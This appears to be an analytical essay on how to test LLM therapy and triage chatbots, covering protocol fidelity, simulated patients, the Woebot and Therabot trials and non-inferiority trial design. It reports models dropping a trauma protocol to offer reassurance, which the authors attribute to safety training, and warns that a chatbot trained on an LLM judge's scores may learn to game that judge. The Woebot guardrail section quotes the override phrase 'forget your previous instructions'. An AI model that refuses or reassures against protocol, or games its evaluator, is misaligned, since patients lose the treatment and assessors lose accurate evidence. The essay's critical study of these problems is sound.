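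UpDoc's clearance would be of little help to a company with a CBT chatbot. UpDoc can't be the chatbot's predicate, because treating depression is a different intended use from managing insulin. The FDA also classes UpDoc under a sparse regulation originally written for lung-function calculators. That regulation doesn't require a clinical trial, but the special controls for prescription therapy software require clinical data.

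There are good reasons to ask for more evidence when a model delivers CBT. Much of the treatment is the conversation itself, and testers have no table of correct replies to check it against. In UpDoc, the conversation gathers facts for a treatment that happens elsewhere, and a tester can compare each recorded reading with the meter.

A chatbot whose LLM only sorts messages, while people write every reply, is a closer match to UpDoc. Its developer could fairly argue that the LLM has the same limited job, but the sorting is harder to check. Someone can look at the meter to see whether a reading was 118 or 180, but two experienced clinicians may disagree about whether "I can't do this any more" means that a patient is tired of the exercises or thinking about suicide.

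## Test whether the model follows the protocol

A developer who wants to rely on an old trial must at least show that the LLM version still delivers the protocol that the trial tested. This is easiest to check when the protocol fixes every step. For example, if a patient reports chest pain, a triage flowchart specifies the next question, and a computer can count how often the product asks it. When the protocol involves helping a depressed teenager choose something to do on Saturday, nobody can list the correct responses in advance, so trained people have to read the conversation and judge whether it followed the protocol.

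### How raters score fidelity

*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) defines adherence as how far the therapist uses the therapy's prescribed methods in sessions. Competence is how skilfully the therapist delivers them. Treatment integrity is a broader measure that also covers whether the therapist kept out methods from other therapies.

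Integrity deserves particular attention because an LLM can easily drift into other therapies. Some scales list only the methods that should appear, so a CBT chatbot that started interpreting dreams would lose no marks as long as it also delivered the CBT.

In the most rigorous studies, at least two people use a validated scale with a detailed manual to score recordings of randomly chosen sessions from different phases of treatment. For CBT, the scale is usually the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which *TherapyGym* (2026) calls the clinical gold standard. The scale has to suit the treatment. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) uses a different one for therapy with people who have psychosis because the general scale misses skills specific to that work.

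Human rating is slow, so researchers increasingly use LLMs instead, but the results can depend heavily on which LLM they pick. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026), three LLMs judged the same chatbot replies to trauma patients. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the replies an average of 0.52 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness, while GPT-5.4 gave them 0.90. The researchers think Opus marked replies down for breaching the protocol and GPT-5.4 marked them up for warmth.

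If the developer also trains the chatbot on the automatic scores, as *TherapyGym* does, the chatbot may learn to produce whatever the LLM judge scores highly, so high scores from that judge are weak evidence that it follows the protocol. An assessor should ask for clinicians' ratings of a sample of the same transcripts, and for how often the clinicians agreed with the LLM judge and with each other.

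### Following a flowchart

In *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested TriageMD, a prototype that runs 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association's *Family Medical Guide*. Each chart is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in advice such as "See your doctor". One LLM component chooses a chart, a second interprets the patient's answers, and a third words the messages. Software holds the chart and moves to the next question only when the second component returns a definite yes or no.

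To test how well TriageMD chooses a chart, the team had four LLMs write opening complaints, 20 for each chart. TriageMD picked the intended chart 84.66% of the time. Some mistakes were harmless. For example, a man with redness and swelling around his eyes got no chart, in which case the system tells people to seek medical attention. More serious mistakes included choosing the anxiety chart instead of the chest pain chart for a 12-year-old girl who described a strange feeling in her chest and added that it made her anxious.

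Liu and colleagues suggest also showing patients the three closest matches, which included the right chart 95.29% of the time. That would help only if patients can recognise the right chart, but they are using the product because they don't know what is wrong.

The second test covered the 930 questions in the charts. The same four LLMs each wrote 40 answers to every question, ranging in style from "Nope" to a remark about tidying a closet. TriageMD handled 99.10% of the answers acceptably. This figure counts some misreadings as acceptable because the system asks again when its confidence is low. Confident misreadings are the dangerous errors, and they occurred with 1.89% of brief answers, 0.35% of detailed ones and 0.31% of hedged ones.

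The rate for brief answers probably matters most, since people often answer yes-or-no questions briefly. It may be somewhat too high, because one of the LLMs tended to write indirect answers when the team had asked for a brief yes. The rate for hedged answers is low, but TriageMD was unsure about roughly three-quarters of them, so a patient who often says "I guess so" would have to confirm many answers and might give up.

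A patient who goes through a chart answers several questions, and one wrong turn can be enough to reach the wrong advice. If each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the share of n-step paths that contain an error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Over six questions, the overall error rate of 0.9% per step would lead to a wrong turn in about 5% of paths, and the 1.89% error rate for brief answers would lead to one in about 11%. To keep wrong turns to 1% of paths, the error rate per step could be no higher than about 0.17%. If the system also has to choose the chart, and chooses correctly 84.66% of the time, only about 80% of patients would start on the right chart and follow it correctly to the end, at the 0.9% error rate.

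The calculation is rough, partly because two branches may end in the same advice, so some wrong turns do no harm. Errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a model that misreads a patient's phrasing once will probably misread it again. The model would then make errors with fewer patients than the formula predicts, but it would make them repeatedly with those patients. Liu and colleagues tested single question-and-answer pairs, so their data don't show how errors are distributed across whole conversations. A developer should run whole conversations and report how many end in the wrong advice, counting missed emergencies separately from needless trips to the doctor.

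The study also didn't score the component that phrases the messages, and TriageMD can't yet detect or recover from its own mistakes. High fidelity to the charts doesn't show that the charts themselves are good. The paper calls them "clinically validated" but cites no trial of them, and the team edited them so that every path ended in a clear action.

### Following a protocol written into a prompt

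Behavioural activation is a treatment for depression in which people plan activities that are likely to lift their mood. Cady, a scripted chatbot, delivers it to young people. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians to turn Cady's script into a long system prompt for GPT-4o. The prompt divides a single session into seven phases, from an introduction to a closing, and gives each one a goal, completion criteria, and examples of good and bad dialogue.

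In early trials of the prompt, giving the chatbot more conversational freedom made it follow the protocol less closely and respond less consistently. The team therefore had it go through the phases in a fixed order. Since developers often adopt an LLM to make conversations freer, they should measure again how closely the chatbot follows the protocol each time they loosen the prompt.

For the main test, GPT-4o also played the patients, in 48 generated sessions. Ten clinicians, eight of them still in advanced training, scored the transcripts on the Quality of Behavioral Activation Scale. The scale has 14 items rated from 0 to 6, and a score of 3 counts as satisfactory for a human therapist. The average score was 4.03, and 13 of the 14 items averaged above 3.

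The chatbot scored highest on procedure, with 5.42 for assessing mood and 4.98 for planning activities. It scored 2.92 for explaining positive reinforcement, the idea that rewarding an activity makes people more likely to repeat it. It reached the satisfactory level on that item in only 27 of the 48 sessions. The clinicians mainly criticized its poor clinical reasoning. For example, it accepted an evening nap as an activity without checking whether a nap was a good idea for that patient.

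Kuhlmeier and colleagues report that the chatbot completed all seven phases in every session. They checked this by looking for signals in the transcripts, including labels the chatbot wrote as it entered each phase, so the result shows that the chatbot announced the phases but not how well it carried them out. Two sessions would have passed an automatic count of phases even though the clinicians' scores were low throughout. One simulated patient kept asking for general self-help advice, and the other kept asking "What if that doesn't help?" The chatbot answered each question and struggled to return to the protocol.

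The scores are also imprecise. For the main results, one clinician scored each session. When another therapist scored 18 sessions again, the agreement between the two sets of scores was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.80. A developer could easily conclude from a low score that the session was bad when the rater was just strict.

The most useful comparison would be with the scripted Cady or a human therapist, but nobody scored either on the same simulated patients, so the 4.03 could be better or worse than the script's score would have been. A developer who has kept the old product can run both versions through the same test. The paper cites design research on Cady but no clinical trial of it, so the evidence of benefit that might carry over is for behavioural activation in general.

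### Users can't tell whether a chatbot follows the script

Sun and colleagues compared four exercise-coaching chatbots that were meant to use motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change, along with some CBT. The scripted chatbot asked nearly all of the experts' questions and the free LLM asked few of them, but when the 43 participants rated how well each chatbot kept to motivational interviewing, both averaged 3.13 out of 5. The LLM that had to choose among the script's branches averaged 3.74, although it asked slightly fewer of the questions than the scripted chatbot.

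The ratings have some value, because motivational interviewing depends partly on whether people feel understood. But they don't measure whether the chatbot covered the material, so a developer who offers them as proof of fidelity should also supply a count of completed steps.

Sun and colleagues then tested a looser design with 21 people over ten days. Experts wrote only the topics, the main questions and some advice, which came to 704 of the original 1,876 lines. At each turn, one LLM decided whether to ask a question, reflect back what the person had said or give advice, and a second LLM wrote the reply. The second LLM could reword the experts' questions and advice, but it wrote only the reflections from scratch.

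Each participant used the scripted chatbot for five days and one of two LLM versions for the other five. Participants rated the partial-script and full-script versions similarly, with no statistically significant difference on any measure. But only about ten people used each version, so the study could have missed all but a large difference. Daily step counts rose with both LLM versions and mostly fell with the scripted chatbot, which is encouraging but weak evidence because the study was so small and short.

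The researchers separately tested how well LLMs choose the type of reply. On transcripts with one label per line, the best model chose the labelled type 63.6% of the time. The researchers argue that this is acceptable because several types of reply may suit the same moment. That is reasonable for exercise coaching, but it would be a weak argument for a product that has to decide whether to ask about a fever.

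### What newer models do

Most of these experiments used versions of GPT-4o. Current models probably follow instructions better, but tests from 2026 still show large failures when the protocol is only text in the prompt.

*Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 LLMs on 7,458 patient cases drawn from 440 clinical guidelines. For each case, the model was given a guideline that could resolve it. In one version of the test, the model got a summary of the case and had to write out each step to a decision. In the other, it had to ask for the facts one question at a time, as a chatbot would.

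| Model | Correct decision from a summary | Correct decision after asking questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% |

GPT-5.4 finished only about three-quarters of the conversations in the required format, which may explain part of its drop in accuracy. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 99% of them and still lost 30 points. A developer who tests a chatbot on written case summaries could therefore badly overestimate its accuracy in conversation.

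Chen and colleagues also measured how far each model strayed from the guideline's path. Their method pairs the model's steps with the guideline's steps in order, and an LLM judge scores how well each pair agrees. The cost of the path is

(1/K) Σ (1 − c)

where K is the number of pairs and c is the agreement for each pair, from 0 to 1. A perfect match costs 0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest cost of any model when asking questions, and it was still 56%. In one case that the paper describes, it reached the right decision after leaving out some questions, adding others and reversing the order. A reversal may be harmless, but leaving out a question can be fatal for the next patient, whose answer would have changed the decision.

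These were synthetic cases, and the guidelines were long documents that an LLM had converted into decision trees, so the scores don't predict how a model would do with a short, well-written protocol. In TriageMD, software tracked the position in the flowchart, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model, rarely chose the wrong branch. Much stronger models often lost their place when they had to keep track of the guideline themselves. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that a developer whose model doesn't follow the protocol reliably should probably try moving the steps into software before paying for a better model.

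Models may also settle on an answer too early. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested six LLMs on conversations between triage nurses and patients, revealing more of each conversation at five points. The models tended to fix on the patient's opening complaint, and seeing more of the conversation did not improve their judgement of urgency. A tester can check for this by changing a single fact late in the conversation and seeing whether the advice changes.

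Safety training may cause a different kind of failure. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients describe a traumatic memory in detail and stay with the distress until it becomes more bearable. Calming them partway through can undo the benefit. Suhas and colleagues gave four LLMs 250 moments from simulated prolonged exposure sessions. In one, a patient was reliving a car crash, and the protocol called for asking the patient to rate their distress. Qwen 3.5 instead told the patient that they were safe and suggested a slow breath.

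Fidelity fell as the patients' distress grew. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.78 out of 1 at routine moments and 0.11 at moments labelled as imminent risk, where two other models scored zero. Only six moments had that label, so the drop there is uncertain. The decline is better established between the 57 moments of ordinary distress and the 175 labelled as close to a crisis. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, for example, fell from 0.58 to 0.34.

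A chatbot should abandon the protocol when someone is about to hurt themselves, but at least one of the moments labelled as imminent risk was a patient remembering a past hostage-taking. Gemini told that patient to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene. Suhas and colleagues blame safety training for such replies, which is plausible, but the four models differ in many other ways and the experiment can't isolate the cause. An average over mostly calm conversations would hide the problem, so developers should report fidelity separately for the most distressed patients.

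### Whether following the protocol helps patients

One argument for expecting an LLM to help patients is that it follows a protocol that worked in a trial. If this argument is right, patients of human therapists who follow a protocol closely should do better than patients of therapists who don't.

Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, combined the results of 36 studies and found almost no relationship between patients' outcomes and therapists' adherence or competence. The correlation with outcomes was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither differed significantly from zero. Each accounted for well under 1% of the variation in outcomes. Webb and colleagues thought that adherence and competence might matter little in the therapies they reviewed, but they urged caution because results varied so much between studies.

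Later reviews found somewhat stronger links. Power and colleagues analysed 62 studies and again found no significant link between adherence and outcome, with a correlation of 0.06. The correlation for competence was higher, at 0.17. But some therapists get better results for reasons unrelated to technique, and in the seven studies that allowed for this, the correlation for competence was only 0.03. Integrity had correlations of 0.15 and 0.23 in the two kinds of study. These results give the most support to the view that fidelity matters, but they come from only seven samples, and researchers defined integrity inconsistently.

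Other reviews disagree on whether adherence or competence is related to treatment outcome. A review of seven CBT studies, cited by Power and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.24 between competence and outcome, but no significant correlation for adherence. In therapy for children and adolescents, *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) found a small but significant correlation of about 0.10 for adherence and none for competence.

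The best objection to Webb and colleagues is that most of these studies compared therapists who all followed the protocol fairly closely, because clinical trials train and supervise therapists to work alike. Small departures from a protocol are weak evidence about what happens when someone leaves out an essential part. Some older studies also counted particular techniques instead of using a proper fidelity scale. And therapists may depart from the protocol because a patient is doing badly, which would make it hard to tell whether the departure caused the patient's poor progress or resulted from it.

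Competence may also matter only at the extremes. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* cites a study of CBT in which competence had no steady relationship with outcome, but the most competent tenth of therapists had the best results and the least competent tenth had the worst. However, *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* found no link in ordinary clinics, where one would expect a clearer one because therapists vary more. Its 85 patients in Stockholm improved a great deal, but neither the adherence nor the competence of their 29 therapists predicted by how much. The study was small, and most of the therapists were competent.

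An LLM can behave in ways outside the range that these studies cover, such as telling a patient to obey the police at a remembered crime scene, which no trained exposure therapist would do. Low fidelity is therefore a serious warning, because patients aren't getting the treatment that the trial tested, but high fidelity is much weaker evidence that they will get better. The behavioural activation chatbot was strongest on procedure and weakest on judgement, and in studies of adults, carrying out the prescribed steps is the part of fidelity with the least evidence linking it to outcome.

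This doubt applies less to triage and dosing. If the rule is that anyone with a fever during chemotherapy should go to hospital, a chatbot that doesn't apply it gives the wrong advice, which matters even without correlational evidence. If a chatbot reliably follows a sound triage rule, that is good evidence that its advice is right, but not that patients will act on it.

### What simulated patients cannot show

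Simulated patients are cheap and put nobody at risk, and a developer can rerun them after every change to the prompt. They can also reveal faults, as they did in the two derailed sessions of behavioural activation. But they tend to be too easy. The clinicians in that study rated the simulated patients 2.75 out of 6 for authenticity and 1.23 for difficulty. They complained most that the patients accepted the chatbot's suggestions too readily. One clinician noted that when real patients are asked what they enjoy, they usually first say they can't think of anything.

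Using GPT-4o for both parts probably made this worse. It is likely to understand its own text, so the conversations may have contained fewer misunderstandings than real ones. The simulated patients in the TriageMD test had even less freedom, because the team told the LLMs which question to answer, in what style and usually whether to say yes or no. Real patients sometimes misunderstand questions, change their minds or leave the most important symptom until last.

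The simulated conversations also never tested the chatbot's instruction to refer suicidal patients to emergency services. Some of the simulated patients had suicidal thoughts in their descriptions, but none of them disclosed these to the chatbot. The clinicians rated the messages 5.90 out of 6 for safety, but that score doesn't measure how the chatbot would respond if someone told it they wanted to die.

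A realistic-looking transcript can still be a poor test. In earlier work, Suhas and colleagues found that real and synthetic sessions of prolonged exposure were almost equally easy to read, scoring 88.1 and 89.2 on a standard readability formula. But the sessions differed in ways that matter for fidelity, such as how often and when the therapist checked the patient's distress.

Kuhlmeier and colleagues recommend writing some of the dangerous moments in advance, such as a patient moving from vague hopelessness to explicit thoughts of suicide, and specifying when the chatbot must respond. They also suggest using different models to play the patients and generating several sessions from each description, since the chatbot may do well in a single session by luck. The next tests use people playing patients, and then real patients under supervision. Clinicians should keep scoring fidelity with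 real patients, because if the patients don't improve, the scores will help to show whether the protocol was ineffective or the model didn't follow it.

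## Test whether patients still benefit and stay safe

In October 2023, Woebot Health tested a move to an LLM by randomly assigning people to two versions of a cut-down program for adults with low mood and anxiety. For two weeks, 81 people used a version with an LLM and 79 used the scripted version. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, by Timothy Campellone and 14 colleagues, reports the results.

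Both versions asked people how they felt and why. People in a bad mood then did an exercise on challenging negative thoughts, and people in a good mood wrote down three things they were grateful for. Since the content was the same, any real difference between the groups probably came from the LLM. The LLM was mostly text-davinci-003, which OpenAI has since withdrawn.

Participants couldn't tell which version they had. About two-thirds of each group believed they had the generative one. This makes the comparison fairer than most in this field, because people who know they have the newer product may rate it more favorably.

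### How the guardrails worked

No participant exchanged messages with the LLM directly. Woebot Health put several checks between them:

1. A classifier looked for signs that the user intended to harm themselves or someone else, or had recently done so. If it found any, the message never reached the LLM, and the app offered a list of helplines.
2. Another classifier, trained on labelled answers from the company's own testing, checked whether the message was on topic. Gibberish and commands such as "forget your previous instructions" led back to the question the app had just asked.
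3. The software placed the message in a prompt that contained the clinicians' rules.
4. Microsoft's Azure service, which hosted the LLM, screened both the prompt and the reply for harmful content, including language about self-harm.
5. The company's software checked that the reply had the required format and contained no word from a banned list. Only then did the user see it.

Before the trial, testers used the app in character as 42 invented people and saw no breach of the rules.

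The self-harm classifier matters most for safety, but Campellone and colleagues don't report how many worrying messages it missed. It flagged messages from at least 17 people in the LLM group and 13 in the scripted group. The trial also excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had a current plan, so it probably tested the classifier on few of the hardest cases.

### What changed for users

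The clearest difference was in how accurately the program restated users' problems. Users confirmed 286 of the LLM version's 292 restatements (98%) and 178 of the scripted version's 258 (69%). Misunderstanding was the most common complaint in the 2017 Woebot trial, so this is a meaningful improvement. It may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, since a tired or unhappy person may confirm a fluent summary even when it isn't quite right.

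Better understanding didn't make people like the program more. Average satisfaction was 23.5 with the LLM and 24 without it, on a scale from 8 to 32. By the end, both groups rated their bond with Woebot at 3.9 out of 5.

People also used the LLM version less, averaging 10.7 sessions and 267 exchanges, compared with 12.7 and 342 for the scripted version. Campellone and colleagues suggest that the LLM was more efficient, which is plausible because a program that interprets a message correctly the first time doesn't have to ask again. Greater efficiency wouldn't explain why people started fewer sessions, though LLM users opened the app on slightly more days (10 against 9). The gaps in sessions and exchanges are each about two standard errors, so chance could just about explain either. If they are real, LLM users got less practice at challenging their thoughts, and the trial can't show whether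 that matters.

The paper doesn't report the symptom scores the company collected, so an assessor should ask for them. In an earlier preview of the results, Woebot Health wrote that symptoms fell in both groups with "no difference in clinical outcomes", but that the study was too small to detect one. The study also had no untreated group, so people might have improved just as much without either version.

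According to MedPath's copy of the registry entry, *Participant Satisfaction With the BUILD Mobile Application*, the trial's main outcome was satisfaction, and the company meant the results to inform a later trial with enough people for statistical tests. It didn't design this trial to settle the question. Participants didn't need symptoms to join. All 15 authors worked for Woebot Health, which paid for the trial and keeps the data confidential.

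### No failures in 2,207 replies

After the trial, two team members each read all 2,207 replies the LLM had written, and the lead investigator settled any disagreements. A reply failed if it gave advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question, but none did.

That comes to 27 generated replies per person, out of an average of 267 exchanges with the app, so writers apparently wrote about nine-tenths of Woebot's replies. The result therefore supports using an LLM to fill certain gaps in a script, but it is much weaker evidence for letting one run the whole session.

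The reviewers disliked four of the replies that passed. In three, Woebot replied in Spanish to one user who had typed in Spanish. The paper's results section counts these as passes, but its limitations section calls them a "guardrail break". The fourth reply went to someone who had said only that they felt hungover. Woebot attributed this to alcohol and added that it "can mean having a good time and creating memories."

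For most people this reply is just odd, but it could encourage someone who drinks to cope with depression. It passed because none of the four rules covered it. A score of 100% means only that the replies broke none of the listed rules, so an assessor should read the rules before the score and ask how many replies the reviewers disliked for other reasons.

None of 2,207 replies failed, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.14% on the failure rate per reply. None of 81 users had a serious or device-related adverse event, which gives an upper limit of 3.7% per user. Patients receive many replies, so each patient's risk of a failure is higher than the risk per reply. If 0.14% of replies fail, a person who gets 27 of them has about a 3.6% chance of receiving at least one failure. Over eight weeks of replies at the same pace, the chance would be about 14%.

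The per-reply limit also assumes that failures occur independently, but three of the four replies the reviewers disliked came from one user in a single session. When faults cluster like this, 2,207 replies to 81 people provide much less information than one reply to each of 2,207 people would. The per-user figure avoids this problem, and it measures how many people come to harm, which is what a safety case is about. If we count the hungover reply as a failure, the upper limit on the share of users who would receive a failed reply rises to about 5.7%.

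### Therabot had staff watching

Dartmouth's LLM chatbot, Therabot, has stronger evidence of benefit. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues recruited 210 adults who had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some got Therabot, which prompted them daily for four weeks and stayed available for another four, while the others went on a waiting list. Therabot users improved more than the waiting-list group in all three conditions, at both four and eight weeks.

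Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. These falls are measured from the users' own starting scores, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. People who know they are on a waiting list also get no attention and may put off helping themselves, which tends to make the other group's treatment look more effective. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active control.

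Therabot's users spent more than six hours with it and sent 260 messages, on average. In the 2017 Woebot trial, the average user spent at most about two hours with the program. Some of Therabot's benefit may come from the extra time. If so, its results would be a poor guide to a product that people use for five minutes a day.

Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies 13 times, for example when Therabot gave medical advice. With roughly 100 people using it, that is about one correction for every 2,000 messages, but also about one for every eight users. (The per-reply rate is well below the 0.14% that the Woebot trial couldn't rule out.)

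The trial therefore tested Therabot under human supervision. A company that sold a similar chatbot without that supervision would be selling a different product, and couldn't cite the trial as evidence that it was safe. The researchers seem to agree, since Dartmouth reports that they warned that generative chatbots can become dangerous to people in a crisis if no clinician oversees them.

### ChatGPT did about as well as a therapy app

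A developer who keeps the protocol and replaces the script is assuming that the protocol produces much of the benefit. The trial in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It compared ordinary ChatGPT with ChatMind, an LLM app built around solution-focused therapy, which helps people find small steps towards what they want instead of analysing the problem. Over three weeks, 44 people were to have nine sessions with ChatMind, 60 were to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 got no intervention.

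Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind (0.47 standard deviations) and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT (0.44) than among people who got nothing. Both differences are smaller than the 3.3 points that the researchers give as the smallest change that matters to patients. Neither chatbot clearly improved anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression.

Kuta and colleagues found no evidence of a difference between ChatMind and ChatGPT, but their trial was too small to show that the two are equally good. The difference on the PHQ-9 was 0.03 standard deviations in ChatMind's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 in its favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's. Either could be better by almost as much as the whole benefit of using a chatbot.

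Adherence was also poor. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, perhaps because ChatMind required a promotional code and had a more rigid format. More than a third of participants did not complete the final survey. Among those who completed the study as planned, the ChatGPT group had slightly better depression results.

People in the trial who talked to a general chatbot also improved, so a fall in PHQ-9 scores is weak evidence that the protocol caused it. The trial doesn't show that protocols are useless, but a developer who wants to show that a protocol caused the improvement should give the comparison group a chatbot without one.

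### What the pooled trials show

Pooled trials should give a more reliable answer than any single trial. In *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) pooled 15 studies published between 2020 and 2025 and analysed scripted and LLM chatbots separately. They measured effects with Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d with a small correction for sample size.

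| | Studies | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, scripted | 8 | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.51 |
| Depression, LLM | 3 | 0.41 | −0.73 to 1.55 |
| Anxiety, scripted | 8 | 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.37 |
| Anxiety, LLM | 5 | 0.71 | −0.33 to 1.76 |

We can't tell from the pooled data whether scripted or LLM chatbots work better. The estimates in the middle column favor LLMs, but the intervals for LLMs are so wide that they include both a very large benefit and considerable harm. In a direct comparison for depression, scripted chatbots came out 0.095 lower, with an interval from 0.75 lower to 0.57 higher.

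The scripted result is only just distinguishable from zero. The effect was larger in longer studies, at 0.04 in those shorter than four weeks, 0.38 in those of four to eight weeks and 0.44 in those that ran longer. None of these figures is statistically significant alone, but the pattern makes sense because people need time to practise what CBT teaches. A two-week trial like Woebot Health's may have ended before either version could have much effect.

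Newer reviews still leave the effects of generative chatbots uncertain. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which covers adolescents and young adults, found significant effects on depression for chatbots that choose prewritten replies but not for generative ones, for which the interval was again wide. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, included ten trials of CBT chatbots, but only two of the chatbots were generative. When they repeated their search in August 2026, they found no more eligible trials.

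### How a non-inferiority trial works

An ordinary trial is designed to show that one treatment beats another. If it finds no significant difference, the treatments may be equally good, or the trial may have been too small to tell them apart. A non-inferiority trial instead requires researchers to decide in advance how much worse the new treatment could be and still be acceptable, and then to show that it isn't worse by that much.

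The largest acceptable loss is the margin, M. If C is the effect of the old treatment and T the effect of the new one, the trial starts from the assumption that

C − T ≥ M

and succeeds if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for C − T is below M. The new treatment then has at most a 2.5% chance of passing if it is really worse by M or more.

FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains how to choose the margin for drug trials, and the same logic applies to software. The largest defensible margin, M1, is the whole effect of the old treatment compared with placebo. A new treatment that passes with this margin works better than placebo. Researchers usually choose a smaller margin, M2, so that the new treatment must keep a worthwhile part of the old one's benefit, commonly half.

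Finding that a new chatbot does about as well as the old treatment means little if the old treatment did nothing during the trial. Two useless chatbots will produce similar results however many people use them. The FDA therefore wants evidence of "assay sensitivity", meaning that the trial could have detected a difference if one existed. In the Woebot trial, the similar results in the two groups might mean that both versions helped or that neither did.

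When participants forget to use the app or fill in questionnaires at random, the groups' results become more alike. This makes it easier for the developer to show non-inferiority, whereas in an ordinary trial it would make a benefit harder to show. An assessor of a non-inferiority trial should therefore check adherence and missing data before looking at the result.

Woebot Health ran a trial comparing its scripted app with a clinician-led CBT group for adolescents. The same design would suit a comparison between a script and an LLM, and it would be easier to run because neither group would need a clinician.

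### How many people the trial needs

Suppose that a developer wants to show that an LLM version keeps at least half of the scripted effect on depression. Du and colleagues' unrounded estimate of that effect is 0.266 standard deviations, so the margin is 0.133. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / M²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 2.5% error rate and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing if the two versions are equally good. With M = 0.133, n is about 890, or almost 1,800 people in total.

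If 15% of participants drop out, the average in Du and colleagues' review, the developer has to recruit about 1,045 per group. Adjusting for each person's starting score reduces the number needed by a quarter, to about 670 per group before dropout, if starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.5.

Small changes in the margin have a large effect on the numbers, because halving the margin quadruples the sample.

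| What the LLM version must show | Margin | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps some of the pooled scripted effect (0.266) | 0.266 | 220 |
| It keeps half of the pooled scripted effect | 0.133 | 890 |
| It keeps half of the effect in studies of four to eight weeks (0.383) | 0.19 | 430 |
| It keeps half of the effect in the 2017 Woebot trial (0.44) | 0.22 | 325 |
| It keeps some effect, if the true scripted effect is at the bottom of its interval (0.020) | 0.020 | 39,000 |

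The 2017 figure comes from one small trial against an ebook, though developers will be tempted to use it. In *Therapeutic Interaction Features*, discussed below, leaving out that trial greatly reduced the disagreement among the studies, so it may well be an outlier. The last row takes M1 from the lower end of the confidence interval instead of the middle, as a cautious statistician might, but no company is going to run the trial this would require.

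Woebot Health's comparison had about 80 people per group. Even if the two versions had produced identical average scores, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have extended about 0.31 in each direction. That is more than the pooled effect of 0.266, so even identical scores wouldn't have ruled out that adding an LLM eliminated the benefit.

### Whether to require one

The best argument for requiring a non-inferiority trial is that nothing else tests the claim developers make. A company that says its old results still apply is claiming that the new version works about as well as the old one, and it can test that. Everyone in the trial gets a treatment. Recruiting 1,800 people is expensive for a clinic but less so for an app with as many users as Woebot had, and one trial in Yuan and colleagues' review had data from 487 people in Malawi.

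However, the benefit the trial is supposed to protect is small and uncertain. Going by the spread of scores in Kuta and colleagues' trial, 0.266 standard deviations is about 1.5 points on the PHQ-9. Half of that is about three-quarters of a point, which no patient would notice. A developer might reasonably ask why it should recruit 1,800 people to rule out a loss that small.

A margin of 3.3 points, the difference that matters to patients, would be too wide. It is more than twice the whole effect of the scripted chatbots, so an LLM version could pass while being worse than no treatment. If the margin has to be smaller than anything a patient would notice, the old product probably did little for the average patient. A larger trial of the new version won't fix that problem with the old evidence.

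The effect may also vary too much between settings to set a margin. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, a 2026 analysis of 11 trials with 2,220 participants, estimated that the true effect in a new but comparable setting would fall between a benefit of 1.50 standard deviations and a harm of 0.58. Removing the 2017 Woebot trial cut the share of variation due to real differences between studies from 87% to 60%, which is still high.

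The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is a draft that also concerns medicines. It recommends adding a placebo group when the old treatment's effect varies a lot, so that the trial itself shows whether the old treatment worked. Where a placebo group isn't possible, it suggests that the developer may have to show that the new treatment is better than the old one.

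Another objection is that a trial of this size could take a year or more, and by then the developer may want to use a different model. Meanwhile, many people have no treatment. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) quotes Jacobson's figure of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider in the United States. This shortage is a good reason to accept an imperfect trial, but it only weakly supports having no trial, because a chatbot that doesn't work won't help people who lack treatment.

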